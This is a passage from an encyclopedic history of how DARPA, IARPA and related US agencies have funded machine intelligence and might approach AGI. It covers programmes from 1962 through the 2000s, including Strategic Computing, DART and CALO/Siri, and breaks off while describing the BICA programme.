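# Military and intelligence funding of artificial general intelligence: DARPA, the AI companies and the state's response

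## How defence agencies fund research, and why AGI might interest them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the closest to developing it. Defence and intelligence agencies took up the subject much earlier. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, has paid for work on machine intelligence since the early 1960s. There are three separate questions about the state's role, which are whether such an agency would want AGI, whether its way of spending money suits such a goal, and what a government does when a private project looks promising. The answers depend a good deal on how the agencies work.

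### AGI, superintelligence and ordinary military AI

Definitions of AGI vary. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its abilities and its skill in using them. The paper draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities, and scores an AI on ten components, each worth a tenth of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and its later model GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with long-term memory among the weakest areas. A system could score 100 per cent and still fail at much expert work, because the standard is a well-educated adult, not a skilled professional in every field.

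Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. An AGI could stand in for an analyst, a programmer or a staff officer; a superintelligence could do things that no human staff could do at all. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its official term for AI of any kind, which is a different matter.)

Most military AI is built for specific tasks and is not AGI. Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director since May 2025, was earlier chief engineer of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort whose team built software to detect and classify objects in aerial video, radar and infrared imagery. Zoldi's *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* describes this work in a report of a speech Winchell gave in May 2026. Such software cannot draft a plan or negotiate a contract, and armed forces can use a great deal of it without taking any interest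 in AGI. About 70 per cent of DARPA's programmes involved some AI, machine learning or autonomy in 2024, but this is weak evidence of interest in AGI. The estimate comes from Matt Turek, then deputy director of the agency's information office, in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an interview at a Washington think tank.

### How DARPA works

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. According to Turek, American officials were alarmed less by the launch than by the size of the payload, because a rocket that could lift it might also carry a nuclear weapon. Four months after the launch, the Department of Defense created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) with a memo of a page and a half. The department added "Defense" to the agency's name in 1972, making it DARPA. DARPA says its mission is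 still "to create and prevent technological surprise".

DARPA pays outside organisations, mostly companies, to do research and has no laboratories of its own. In fiscal 2020 industry did 62 per cent of the work and universities 18 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress. About 100 of the agency's roughly 200 government employees were then programme managers. They come from universities and companies for three to five years, and about a quarter leave each year. A manager invents a programme, picks the teams and can end their funding, though the head of the office and the agency's director must agree. Managers may ask outside experts to review proposals but need not. At the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic research, programme managers generally inherit existing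 programmes and choose projects largely by a review panel's rankings.

This arrangement lets one manager who is convinced of a speculative goal start a programme that most of the field thinks premature, but that manager will be gone in five years and a successor may have other interests. The Congressional Research Service records related criticisms that turnover makes the agency lose institutional memory and duplicate work, and that managers who recruit their own successors keep drawing on the same network.

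Before a programme starts, its manager has to answer eight questions that George Heilmeier, director from 1975 to 1977, left behind. In substance, DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* runs:

1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it now, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who cares, and what difference would success make?
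5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What mid-term and final exams will show whether it has worked?

DARPA then issues a public solicitation. Its technical offices also keep general calls open for outside ideas, and *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026) shows the procedure for one of them. A team first sends an abstract. Officials discard abstracts that lack originality or a grasp of the military problem, judge the rest on technical merit and cost, and invite a few teams to write full proposals. They exclude work that would mainly make small improvements to existing technology, and they want the cost to be in proportion to the office's resources. Winners may receive an ordinary contract, a grant, or an "other transaction", which is a flexible agreement outside the procurement rules. Congress first allowed DARPA to use these agreements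 in 1989 so that it could work with companies unwilling to deal with those rules. DARPA also runs open competitions, with prizes of up to $10 million.

DARPA typically funds a project for three to five years, about long enough to find out whether the idea is feasible. The programme manager sets milestones in advance and measures the teams against them, and if progress stalls, the money goes to other work. Some of the ideas DARPA has funded this way were very odd. In the 1970s it supported research on telepathy and psychokinesis for espionage, and it once paid for a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungles of Vietnam, a project that a director cancelled before Congress could notice. Given that history, DARPA would be unlikely to reject AGI for sounding far-fetched. Politics has constrained the agency more. In 2003 Congress restricted the use of funds for Total Information Awareness,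 a DARPA programme to search a vast database for signs of terrorism, after critics attacked it as an intrusion on Americans' privacy.

### IARPA, and the offices that buy and field

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which began work in 2007, applies DARPA's model to research for the US intelligence agencies. Its managers also serve for three to five years, and write the goals, milestones and tests. IARPA starts a programme only when it has both a powerful idea and an exceptional person to run it. It accepts failure if the work was sound and the teams document the results in full.

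The difference lies partly in the customer, since IARPA looks for solutions to problems of intelligence work, such as searching speech in foreign languages or forecasting political events. It also puts unusual weight on measurement. According to Federal Times' *How IARPA predicts the unpredictable* (2015), about a quarter of every programme's budget went to testing and evaluation, and much of the testing consisted of tournaments in which research teams competed on real problems, such as predicting elections. In *Organization*, a description from 2013, IARPA promises "clearly defined and measurable end goals". This emphasis on measurement suits research on a single ability, such as transcribing a language, better than research on general intelligence.

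DARPA and IARPA leave it to others to equip soldiers and spies. IARPA's *About Us* states that it does not deploy technology to the field but hands results to the intelligence agencies. DARPA also passes on its results, including to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which buys and fields AI and took the name Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. A company can also commercialise DARPA-funded research and sell the resulting product to the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon. Turek said that this indirect route is sometimes the most efficient, since the company then maintains the product at its own expense.

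The division of labour matters for AGI because a company with a finished model has little need of a research agency and deals more naturally with the buyers and testers. In December 2025 Congress put the CDAO's chief in charge of a team that must assess the major AI systems in Pentagon use by 2028, according to the summary in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation.

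### Four ways a state can act

A state interested in an AGI project can pay for the research, buy the product, restrict or inspect the work, or take control of it.

A defence agency can fund research or buy a finished product. When it funds research, it chooses the problem and carries the risk of failure, and in exchange it shapes what researchers do years before anyone has something to sell. This works only on people who need the money. By the time a product exists, the developer has already decided what to build, and the state exerts influence by negotiating the price and the permitted uses, and by threatening to buy from someone else.

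A state can restrict or inspect a project that it neither funds nor buys from. Officials may forbid publication or export, or demand access for tests, while private owners continue to direct the work. A milder approach is to give advice. According to Lawfare, Congress has told the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government systems, to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. The strongest form of involvement is control, where the state decides who does the work, where and for what purpose, either by taking over a company or by starting its own project. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, in which the US government built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

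In practice these roles overlap. A big enough customer can dictate terms almost as an owner would, and a funder can make secrecy a condition of a grant. DARPA promises in *Structured for innovation* that its awards for fundamental research carry no limits on publication, but under the 2026 solicitation the government alone decides whether a project counts as fundamental. A team that took DARPA's money for work on AGI could not be sure in advance that it would be free to publish that work.

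### Why a defence agency would want AGI

Of the reasons AGI might interest DARPA, avoiding technological surprise is the closest to the agency's founding purpose. Sputnik frightened Washington because the same rocket could carry a nuclear warhead. AGI would raise the same worry in a more extreme form, because a system that can do nearly all cognitive work in an office can, by definition, also do most of the cognitive work of weapons design, code-breaking and war planning. A government that saw a rival demonstrate such a system would have to assume it could do this military work too.

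The same breadth would make AGI useful to every part of a military. While a better submarine helps the navy, an AGI would also help the army's logistics staff and the lawyers. DARPA has particular reason to be interested because it is separate from the individual services and, according to the Congressional Research Service, works across their traditional boundaries.

Defence agencies might also be interested in AGI because they fear a rival's lead, and the evidence for this motive is more direct. In the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported the provision while the bill was pending. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering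 Committee")* (2025), the committee must be formed by April 1, 2026, meet every quarter, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. LawAI says its work includes policy on the evaluation and governance of AGI. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that pressed for parts of the act, says the committee will also assess how far adversaries and competitors have come towards AGI. The provision is good evidence that Congress wants the military to take AGI seriously, but weaker evidence of what the military itself wants. It also requires only forecasting and planning, which is much less than funding development.

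### Why it might not pay for it

AGI has no defined mission. No commander has a formal requirement for general intelligence, so an office that buys equipment to meet such requirements would not know where to start. This is less of an obstacle for DARPA, which often works where the military need is unclear at the outset and whose programmes do not have to meet formal requirements. But a DARPA programme manager still has to say who cares about the work and what difference success would make. Saying that AGI would help everyone with everything is too vague for a director who must choose between programmes.

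The lack of an agreed milestone is more serious, because the method depends on exams that the manager sets in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their paper because AGI had no concrete definition, and a programme could in principle adopt their score as its final exam. But another manager could defend different abilities or weights, and a general could not use the score to judge whether to trust the system in combat. An agency is more likely to break the goal into parts it can test, such as learning from few examples or translating speech, and fund those. It may then advance the field a good deal without ever running an AGI programme.

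Finally, companies already supply general-purpose AI models. DARPA's entire budget for fiscal 2026 is $4.3 billion, which has to cover biology, space and aircraft as well as computing. In May 2026 Winchell said, in Zoldi's paraphrase, that DARPA is not trying to compete with the companies that build frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Two years earlier, Turek had said that the government holds huge stores of satellite imagery, but that companies train their models on more or less everything people have put on the internet, which the Pentagon cannot easily match.

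In March 2024, Turek also doubted that larger models and more data would by themselves produce human-level intelligence, though he stressed how uncertain he was. Models have improved a great deal since, so the remark mainly records a senior DARPA official's view at the time. His other argument has held up better. Companies choose their markets and look for uses that attract customers quickly, such as summarising documents. A military cannot always choose, because an adversary may force it to act, and some of its decisions kill people. Industry had no business reason to start with those decisions. Turek described his office's aim as AI "that we can bet our lives on". On that view, research money does the most good when it goes to the reliability that ordinary customers do not demand.

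## ARPA's funding of machine intelligence, 1962–1993

Between 1962 and 1993 ARPA, later DARPA, funded machine intelligence in two very different ways. In the 1960s it gave a few laboratories generous grants and let them choose their own problems. In 1983 it began a planned programme, in which it promised three military applications and a wide range of underlying technology. Neither approach produced anything close to AGI, but their lasting results differed in ways that bear on whether DARPA's methods suit that goal.

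### Before ARPA's money

The field began with private money. In 1956 researchers met for a summer at Dartmouth College to work on the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, and companies paid for their own staff. The organisers included Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, industrial researchers like these lent credibility to young academics such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. But IBM's interest soon declined, and around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI.

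The military was already funding AI research on a small scale. The Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw that proved theorems in mathematical logic. At MIT, McCarthy and Minsky set up their AI project in 1957 on a spoken agreement with the director of a military-funded electronics laboratory, who gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. IBM was losing interest, so a rich and patient funder could greatly influence what these researchers did next.

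### Licklider's office

In 1961 ARPA took over a large computer that the Air Force no longer needed, along with the task of studying command and control, meaning how commanders gather information and give orders. The work became the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) in 1962, and its first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, arrived that October. He believed that nobody could do much for command and control without first building computers that people could work with directly, so he looked for the best academic computing centres and began giving them contracts.

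Licklider argued in 1964 that AI was central to ARPA's mission because it was a key to advanced command-and-control systems. This argument was loose enough to justify nearly any research. His office, under him and its next few directors, paid for work on problem solving, language, pattern recognition, theorem proving, graphics and robots.

ARPA's largest early commitment was at MIT, where Project MAC developed time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once. About a third of the project's $2.3 million annual budget went to AI, with few specific objectives. McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and founded an AI laboratory there. In 1965 IPTO raised Stanford's allocation, and the university bought better computers and started five large AI projects. The Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Newell and Simon worked, was another main centre.

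The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate contract laboratory, joined them in 1966. Its AI centre had what sounds like a more military purpose, to develop machines that could gather and transmit information in a hostile environment. SRI's researchers decided to build a mobile robot, Shakey, and found that they first had to do basic research on planning, language and vision. One result was STRIPS, a planning system that described each action by the conditions it required and the changes it made, then searched for a sequence of actions to reach the goal. Researchers continued to use these ideas long after Shakey was retired.

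The National Research Council reports that for the first ten to fifteen years, the leading researchers could treat their work as essentially free of immediate applications. They could follow a problem from one area into another. This freedom also suited the training of graduate students, and enrolments at the centres grew quickly. Newell later said that nothing like ARPA's effort had been "in our wildest imaginings". The money also concentrated power in a top tier of four institutions, with nine universities some way below them.

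ARPA's funding of machine intelligence may be as close as a defence agency has come to paying for general intelligence without saying so. Many of the researchers wanted to find general methods, and one of Newell and Simon's programs, written before ARPA's money arrived, was called the General Problem Solver. ARPA never had to decide whether it shared that ambition, because it could tell the Pentagon that it was improving command and control while the laboratories worked on whatever they thought intelligence required.

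### The Mansfield Amendment and the first cuts

The arrangement began to get stricter in 1969, when Lawrence Roberts became IPTO's director and made AI a formal programme with subprogrammes. This gave AI its own budget line, which officials had to defend to the Pentagon, the administration and Congress. That November, amid protest against the Vietnam War and the military's hold on university science, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. Roberts and his successors could no longer justify AI with a general promise about future command systems.

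MIT, Stanford and Carnegie continued to receive money at nearly the old rate, but officials wanted interim reports and more tangible results. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for his country's research council and was especially harsh about robotics. The Pentagon set up its own panel, which raised some of the same questions. DARPA moved funds out of robotics, and SRI suffered badly because it had committed so heavily to the field. Historians and participants disagree about how much Lighthill's report mattered in the United States. Saul Amarel, who later directed IPTO, said it had no effect there.

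People now call this period of falling funding and interest, usually dated from 1974 to 1980, the first "AI winter". The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed his colleagues for it. He said they had promised DARPA too much, then promised more because no new proposal could promise less than the last one. He also recalled talk at DARPA of teaching some of them a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

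There is less evidence that the whole field collapsed. Membership of the main professional group for AI researchers in the United States almost tripled between 1973 and 1978, from 1,241 to 3,500. The laboratories ARPA had favoured lost much of their freedom, and some lost funding, but the field kept growing. By then many people could do AI research without a large ARPA contract, and ARPA's earlier grants had helped to train them.

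### Speech Understanding Research, 1971–1976

The Speech Understanding Research programme shows the new approach at work on a single ability. Roberts started it in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. The committee's chairman, J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had told him that no one could make a computer understand human speech. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisory board, which included Newell and Licklider, recommended a more modest target:

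- a vocabulary of 1,000 words, limited to one subject;
- a small number of speakers;
- continuous speech in a quiet room.

Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow with five more. The main research groups were Carnegie Mellon University (the former Carnegie Institute), SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies. At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy came closest to the targets and may have beaten them. Its designers had built in a great deal of information about possible utterances, so Harpy only had to find the best match among sentences it already allowed for. This made the problem manageable, but Harpy could fail when a speaker departed from the expected word order.

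Nobody had fully specified at the start how to judge whether the programme had succeeded. Some of DARPA's own managers concluded that it had missed its objectives, and DARPA ended it without going on to the second five years. Licklider thought it had met its main objectives but had no "conspicuously good demonstrable device" to show for it. Another critic of the decision thought that, more generally, it was dangerous to impose short-term milestones on an undeveloped field.

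That criticism is partly right, because a stricter exam might not have helped. A system can pass a test of 1,000 words by exploiting the test's limits, and passing is then little evidence of how it would handle speech in general. But the programme also paid for something better than Harpy. James and Janet Baker, two doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon, ignored grammar and meaning and calculated which words were likely to follow one another. Their program, Dragon, used hidden Markov models, a statistical method for inferring a hidden sequence (here the words) from an observed one (the sounds). Many people in AI thought this hardly counted as intelligence.

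The Bakers took the method to IBM and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984 and gave Dragon its first contract in 1986. In 1997 Dragon released a continuous dictation product with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. This was 26 years after the DARPA programme began, more than five times as long as DARPA had initially been willing to wait.

Having learned from the quarrel over the tests, DARPA agreed evaluation methods with researchers in advance in its later programmes. Annual trials on common material attracted British and French groups as well as American companies. Participants could see which techniques worked and adopted them quickly. The National Research Council says this may have narrowed the range of approaches, which is a serious drawback when the best idea comes from outside the mainstream, as it did with the Bakers.

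### A plan for machine intelligence

In the early 1980s Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project, a large effort to build computers for AI. American officials feared for their country's lead in computing and for the weapons that depended on it. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of DARPA's response, adds two other political causes, President Reagan's expansion of the armed forces and the Falklands War, which had just shown how vulnerable a modern navy was to "smart" weapons. Many veterans of the programme preferred a technical explanation, that better chips, new computer designs and advances in AI had all become ready at about the same time. Robert Kahn, then IPTO's director, supplied the technical vision, and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, used the Japanese threat to help sell it to Congress.

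DARPA published its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983. It drew the programme as a pyramid, and each layer depended on the one below:

1. At the bottom was infrastructure, such as networks, design tools and services for making prototype chips.
2. Above it came microelectronics, in silicon and in gallium arsenide, a material that resists radiation better.
3. The next layer was computer architecture, including machines that run many calculations in parallel.
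4. These machines would run AI software for vision, speech, language, navigation and planning.
5. The software would serve three military applications, one each for the Army, the Air Force and the Navy.

DARPA wanted to advance all these layers together and connect them, whereas most research programmes attack one problem or spread money across a field. Demanding applications would "pull" the technology along by giving the chip designers and programmers targets to meet.

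Roland and Shiman write that the machines DARPA had in mind would see, hear, speak and think like a human, and on that description the Strategic Computing programme was an AGI programme. DARPA's own plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), is more cautious. It promises "human-like" abilities in planning and reasoning, but expects an autonomous vehicle's vision and movement to be at least comparable to those of "lower animals". It also says that engineers could develop functions such as vision and speech once and use them in many systems, but would have to design planning and reasoning afresh for each application. DARPA therefore did not expect the abilities closest to general intelligence to generalise. *Computer technology*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, likewise describes the aim as computers that would support human intelligence or, in some cases, act autonomously.

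DARPA had a military reason to want more adaptable machines. It described a radar that both sides in a recent conflict had used. The radar could track aircraft automatically, but it failed when the enemy sent in four planes together that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. It jittered around the middle of the group and lost all four. The solution was simple, but nobody in the field could program it into the radar. Programmers at home had to write and test new software, which crews then flew to the radar sites. Even as an emergency effort, this took several days. A machine that could reason about a new situation would have had a large advantage.

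### The three applications

DARPA intended the Autonomous Land Vehicle to be a reconnaissance vehicle for the Army. It would cross up to 50 km of country without a driver, at up to 60 km an hour. It would plan its route from a digital map, avoid obstacles, recognise landmarks, and then identify targets and report what it found. Much of the reasoning would come from an expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as a list of rules. DARPA estimated that the system would need 6,500 rules for navigation and would have to apply 7,000 per second. Existing systems averaged about 2,000 rules and applied between 50 and 100 per second.

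Vision was a bigger obstacle. It required 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while the most powerful conventional computers of the day could execute 30 to 40 million. DARPA was therefore asking for a machine at least 250 times faster that took up no more than 15 cubic feet and drew less power than an electric kettle.

The Air Force would get the Pilot's Associate. Pilots in combat had more information and switches than they could manage, so the Associate would take over routine jobs, detect the early signs of a malfunction and adjust the controls if enemy fire damaged a wing. The pilot would speak to it over the noise of the cockpit and train it to his habits. It would also carry advice from more experienced pilots and automatically share some of what it learned with the Associates in other aircraft. DARPA planned to build it in stages and test it with combat pilots, first in simulators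 and later in research aircraft.

For the Navy, DARPA proposed a battle management system to advise the commander of an aircraft carrier group. It would assemble a picture of the battle, rank the enemy's likely intentions, suggest courses of action and simulate their outcomes, explaining its reasons throughout. Once the commander had chosen a course of action, the system would write and distribute the operation plan, watch for departures from it and afterwards revise its own rules. It would need about 20,000 rules and a processing speed of 10 billion instructions per second. DARPA could build on expert systems that it and the Navy were already developing for the carrier *Carl Vinson*.

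The schedule called for increasingly difficult demonstrations. Spending on tools would come early, spending on the underlying technology would peak around fiscal 1987 and 1988, and spending on applications would grow rapidly in the late 1980s. DARPA expected the whole programme to peak around 1990.

The results fell well short of this. The land vehicle achieved some of its aims in autonomous navigation, using video cameras, laser scanners and inertial sensors, but it did not become the Army's reconnaissance vehicle. Together with Navlab, a related project at Carnegie Mellon, it prepared the way for later military robots and driverless cars. In battle management, Roland and Shiman list several separate expert systems, for jobs such as assessing force requirements and generating operation plans, as well as a parallel project for land warfare. These separate aids did not amount to a single adviser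 that understood the battle.

According to the National Research Council, contractors on the major projects struggled to meet their milestones, sometimes because the AI did not work well enough and sometimes because they could not fit it into a larger system. The second problem was central because DARPA's plan depended on developing the layers together and connecting them. Roland and Shiman conclude that "the connection failed".

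### Disputes, money and the second winter

The managers had never quite agreed on what kind of program they were running. Kahn saw progress as moving up the pyramid, from better infrastructure and chips to machine intelligence at the top. Cooper cared more about connecting researchers with industry and the armed forces. In November 1984 DARPA had a separate office for engineering applications under Clinton Kelly, while Kahn kept IPTO. The two offices did not merge until June 1986, so for 19 months the applications and the research they depended on had different heads.

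By then both Kahn and Cooper had left. Seven people, one of them an acting director, led DARPA between 1983 and 1993. The agency's usual turnover is tolerable for a standalone project of three to five years, but it is a much greater problem for a ten-year plan whose parts make sense only together.

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician, took over the computing office in November 1987, just when the plan called for the applications to expand. He cut AI funding heavily. He thought DARPA should "surf" on technologies that were about to succeed instead of "dog paddle", and he did not believe that AI was the next wave.

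The funding figures show a more complicated pattern than the sudden collapse usually described. The table compares DARPA's planned budget with the National Research Council's figures for AI research. The third column is the difference between federal totals with and without Strategic Computing.

| Year | Planned cost of Strategic Computing ($m) | Strategic Computing in federal AI totals ($m) | All DARPA spending on AI research ($m) |
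|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 50 | 49 | 78 |
| 1985 | 95 | 63 | 112 |
| 1986 | 150 | 116 | 179 |
| 1987 | not set | 92 | 180 |
| 1988 | not set | 115 | 187 |

DARPA had expected the first five years to cost about $600 million, but the federal totals add up to $435 million. Some of the gap may be work on chips and computers that was not counted as AI, but on these figures the programme was spending less than planned before Schwartz arrived. DARPA's total AI spending was highest in 1988, but basic research had already fallen, from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988. Long-term work later declined further, as DARPA's budget for basic information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

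The private market for AI had also declined by then. Strategic Computing had helped to inflate it by encouraging investors to back companies that sold expert systems and expensive computers designed to run LISP, the main programming language of AI. From 1987 ordinary workstations from Sun Microsystems and others did the same work for less, and the market for LISP machines collapsed. Customers also found that expert systems, which DARPA had chosen for all three of its applications, were often brittle, since a small change in working practices could make one useless. The second AI winter, usually dated from 1987, therefore had commercial causes as well as Schwartz's cuts.

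IPTO had supported a handful of laboratories in the 1960s, but about 60 per cent of Strategic Computing's funds went to industry. Of its 30 prime contractors in software and AI, more than 20 were established defence companies. Relying on these companies gave DARPA a better route to the armed forces, but it probably brought in fewer people with unorthodox ideas.

### Did DART repay thirty years of spending?

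Defenders of DARPA's record often cite the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which helped military planners move troops and supplies. Planners have to check that enough ships and aircraft are available at the right times, and a single change can upset the rest of the schedule. DART combined databases with automated planning so that staff could test and revise plans quickly. Its developers built a prototype in about eight weeks, and the military used it in the Gulf War of 1990–91. According to the usual account, by 1995 DART had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI in the previous thirty years.

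There is little evidence that DART repaid ARPA's whole investment in AI. A National Research Council note traces a milder version of the claim to 1994, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, the field's professional society, paraphrased a former ARPA director as saying that DART had justified the investment. The remark is second-hand and comes from an organisation with an obvious interest in AI funding. It is also a judgement with no figure attached, and showing that DART repaid the investment would require an account of the savings.

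DARPA spent about $735 million on AI research between 1984 and 1988, so DART would have had to save more than that to cover just five of the thirty years. Accounts of what it saved in the war range from millions of dollars to billions. It is also unclear what planners would have done without DART, though they would presumably have got most of the cargo to Saudi Arabia by slower methods. The timing casts further doubt on the savings. If DARPA's contractors proposed the tool in November 1990 and spent eight weeks on the prototype, much of the deployment was over by the time it arrived.

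DART was probably a useful success, and it is reasonable to say that it showed a military return on AI research. The claim that it repaid thirty years of DARPA's AI funding is not an established fact. DART solved a well-defined transport problem, but writers sometimes confuse it with the battle management system in the 1983 plan, which was meant to be an adviser that could judge an enemy's intentions at sea.

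### Failure or infrastructure

DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing over the decade, in addition to its other computing research, but did not achieve machine intelligence. If that was the goal, the programme failed, as Roland and Shiman say. They also credit it with some remarkable technical successes, and in 2002 they thought it was too soon for a full judgement.

*Strategic Computing*, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the DARPA programme of that name, deserves some weight because of how it was written. DARPA commissioned the book, argued with the authors' university about control of the findings and eventually withdrew its money. Howard Frank, the official who first moved to cancel the book, reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one. Roland and Shiman never got full access to DARPA's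 records, but they collected papers from former staff and interviewed them at length. The former staff disagreed with one another about the programme's goals, methods and achievements.

The reply to the charge of failure is that the lower layers of the pyramid outlasted the top. DARPA supported MOSIS, a service that made chips from researchers' designs, and paid for parallel computers such as the Connection Machine. It also funded graduate students in AI and chip design, fields where it thought there were too few. The National Research Council makes a similar case for the whole period since 1962, arguing that DARPA's money created an academic discipline and that the results ended up inside larger products, where few people noticed them.

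Counting only the products that worked would not test this argument fairly, since companies might have developed many of them anyway.

 

The Council also relied largely on published accounts and on interviews with leaders of AI research centres, some of which existed because of ARPA funding. It calls the returns on public investment "clearly enormous" but concedes that the benefits are difficult to measure. The claim about the discipline is the stronger part of its case, because IBM had backed away from AI by 1960 and ARPA then supplied most of the country's AI funding for three decades. DARPA's contribution is harder to determine for the 1980s, when investors were eager to fund AI.

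In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of the history, the computer scientist Bowen notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while DARPA spent huge sums on AI, and wonders what the same money might have done for networking. The contrast is a little unfair to DARPA, because the web runs on the internet, which grew out of a network that IPTO started in the 1960s, and networks were part of the 1983 plan. Still, the contrast suggests that the agency's least ambitious-sounding work on computers may have had the largest effect.

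The disappointment may also have been a matter of timing. In *ARPA and SCI*, an essay on the same history, Gwern suggests that the programme may have met bottlenecks that no one could have overcome at the time. This is plausible, since by the plan's own estimates vision alone needed computers hundreds of times faster than any conventional machine then available. If Gwern is right, better management would have made the programme tidier without changing the result much. Bad timing would not excuse the schedule, however, because DARPA had estimated the size of the gap and still promised to close it.

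In the early 1990s DARPA's managers kept what had worked, the parallel computers and their supporting technology, and regrouped it under the name "high performance computing". They replaced machine intelligence as the stated goal with a set of "grand challenges", such as modelling the weather.

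## DARPA and IARPA programmes on general abilities, 2003–2022

In the early 2000s DARPA again made machine intelligence a stated goal, under the name "cognitive systems". Its computing office wanted machines that could reason, learn from experience, take advice, explain themselves and respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations. These abilities make up a good part of general intelligence, but neither DARPA nor IARPA presented the programmes that followed as attempts at AGI. During the same years a few private teams were openly trying to build AGI, with very different kinds of funding.

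### CALO and Siri

DARPA (2003) announced the first large contracts under its Perceptive (later Personalized) Assistant that Learns programme, or PAL. Carnegie Mellon received $7 million for the first phase of a five-year contract to build RADAR, which would help managers with email, meetings and reports. SRI International received $22 million for CALO, an assistant that would also learn from its user and help when something unexpected happened. SRI shared the work with 20 subcontractors, including MIT, Stanford and Boeing. According to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, the five-year project cost $150 million and involved more than 300 researchers.

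MIT Technology Review's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007) describes CALO in its fourth year. The software analysed patterns in a user's email to identify which people and projects mattered, then sorted new messages accordingly. It also transcribed meetings and turned them into to-do lists and appointments. A user could teach it a routine, such as buying a book online, without programming.

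SRI's researchers expected each of these abilities to improve the others. Speech recognition was still poor, but CALO could better guess what people had said by using information about who was in the room, which documents they were discussing and what slang they used. However, each learning component produced uncertain information in its own form, so Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington and others worked on an engine that combined logic with probability to keep the whole system consistent. Domingos called the project "insanely ambitious", though he thought the research would be worthwhile even if CALO failed.

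DARPA evaluated CALO every year on how much it had learned, and the researchers had to use it in their own work. This was a better test of general intelligence than requiring a fixed vocabulary or a set number of rules, because a team could not pass just by programming the answers in advance. But CALO only had to learn office work, and success at that would have been little evidence that it could learn anything else.

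Parts of PAL reached the Army in Command Post of the Future, which DARPA describes as combining several data feeds in a single display. PAL's commercial result, Siri, was much better known. SRI had been asking phone companies what their customers needed, and some of them had begun to sponsor its research. William Mark, an SRI vice president, said in Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) that his colleagues applied CALO's concept of an office assistant to mobile phones. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let SRI license results that the government had paid for. SRI founded Siri as a separate company in 2007. SRI's *Siri* records that the company raised $24 million before Apple bought it in April 2010.

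DARPA deserves a good deal of credit for Siri, but judging by Mark's account, the phone companies' interest mattered too. The assistant that Apple put on the iPhone in 2011 mainly carried out spoken requests. The more general goal was a machine that learned how its owner worked and adapted without an engineer, but no such machine became a mass-market product at that time.

### Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures

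DARPA's Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) programme began in October 2005 and came closer to AGI. Its researchers would study how the parts of the brain work together and design software that worked the same way. Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) quotes DARPA's reasoning that engineers could write specialised software for almost any well-defined problem, but their systems lacked "the general, flexible learning abilities of human cognition". DARPA chose eight teams for the first phase. Most members were academics, but the teams also included Numenta, a company that the inventor Jeff Hawkins had recently founded to build software modelled on the cortex.

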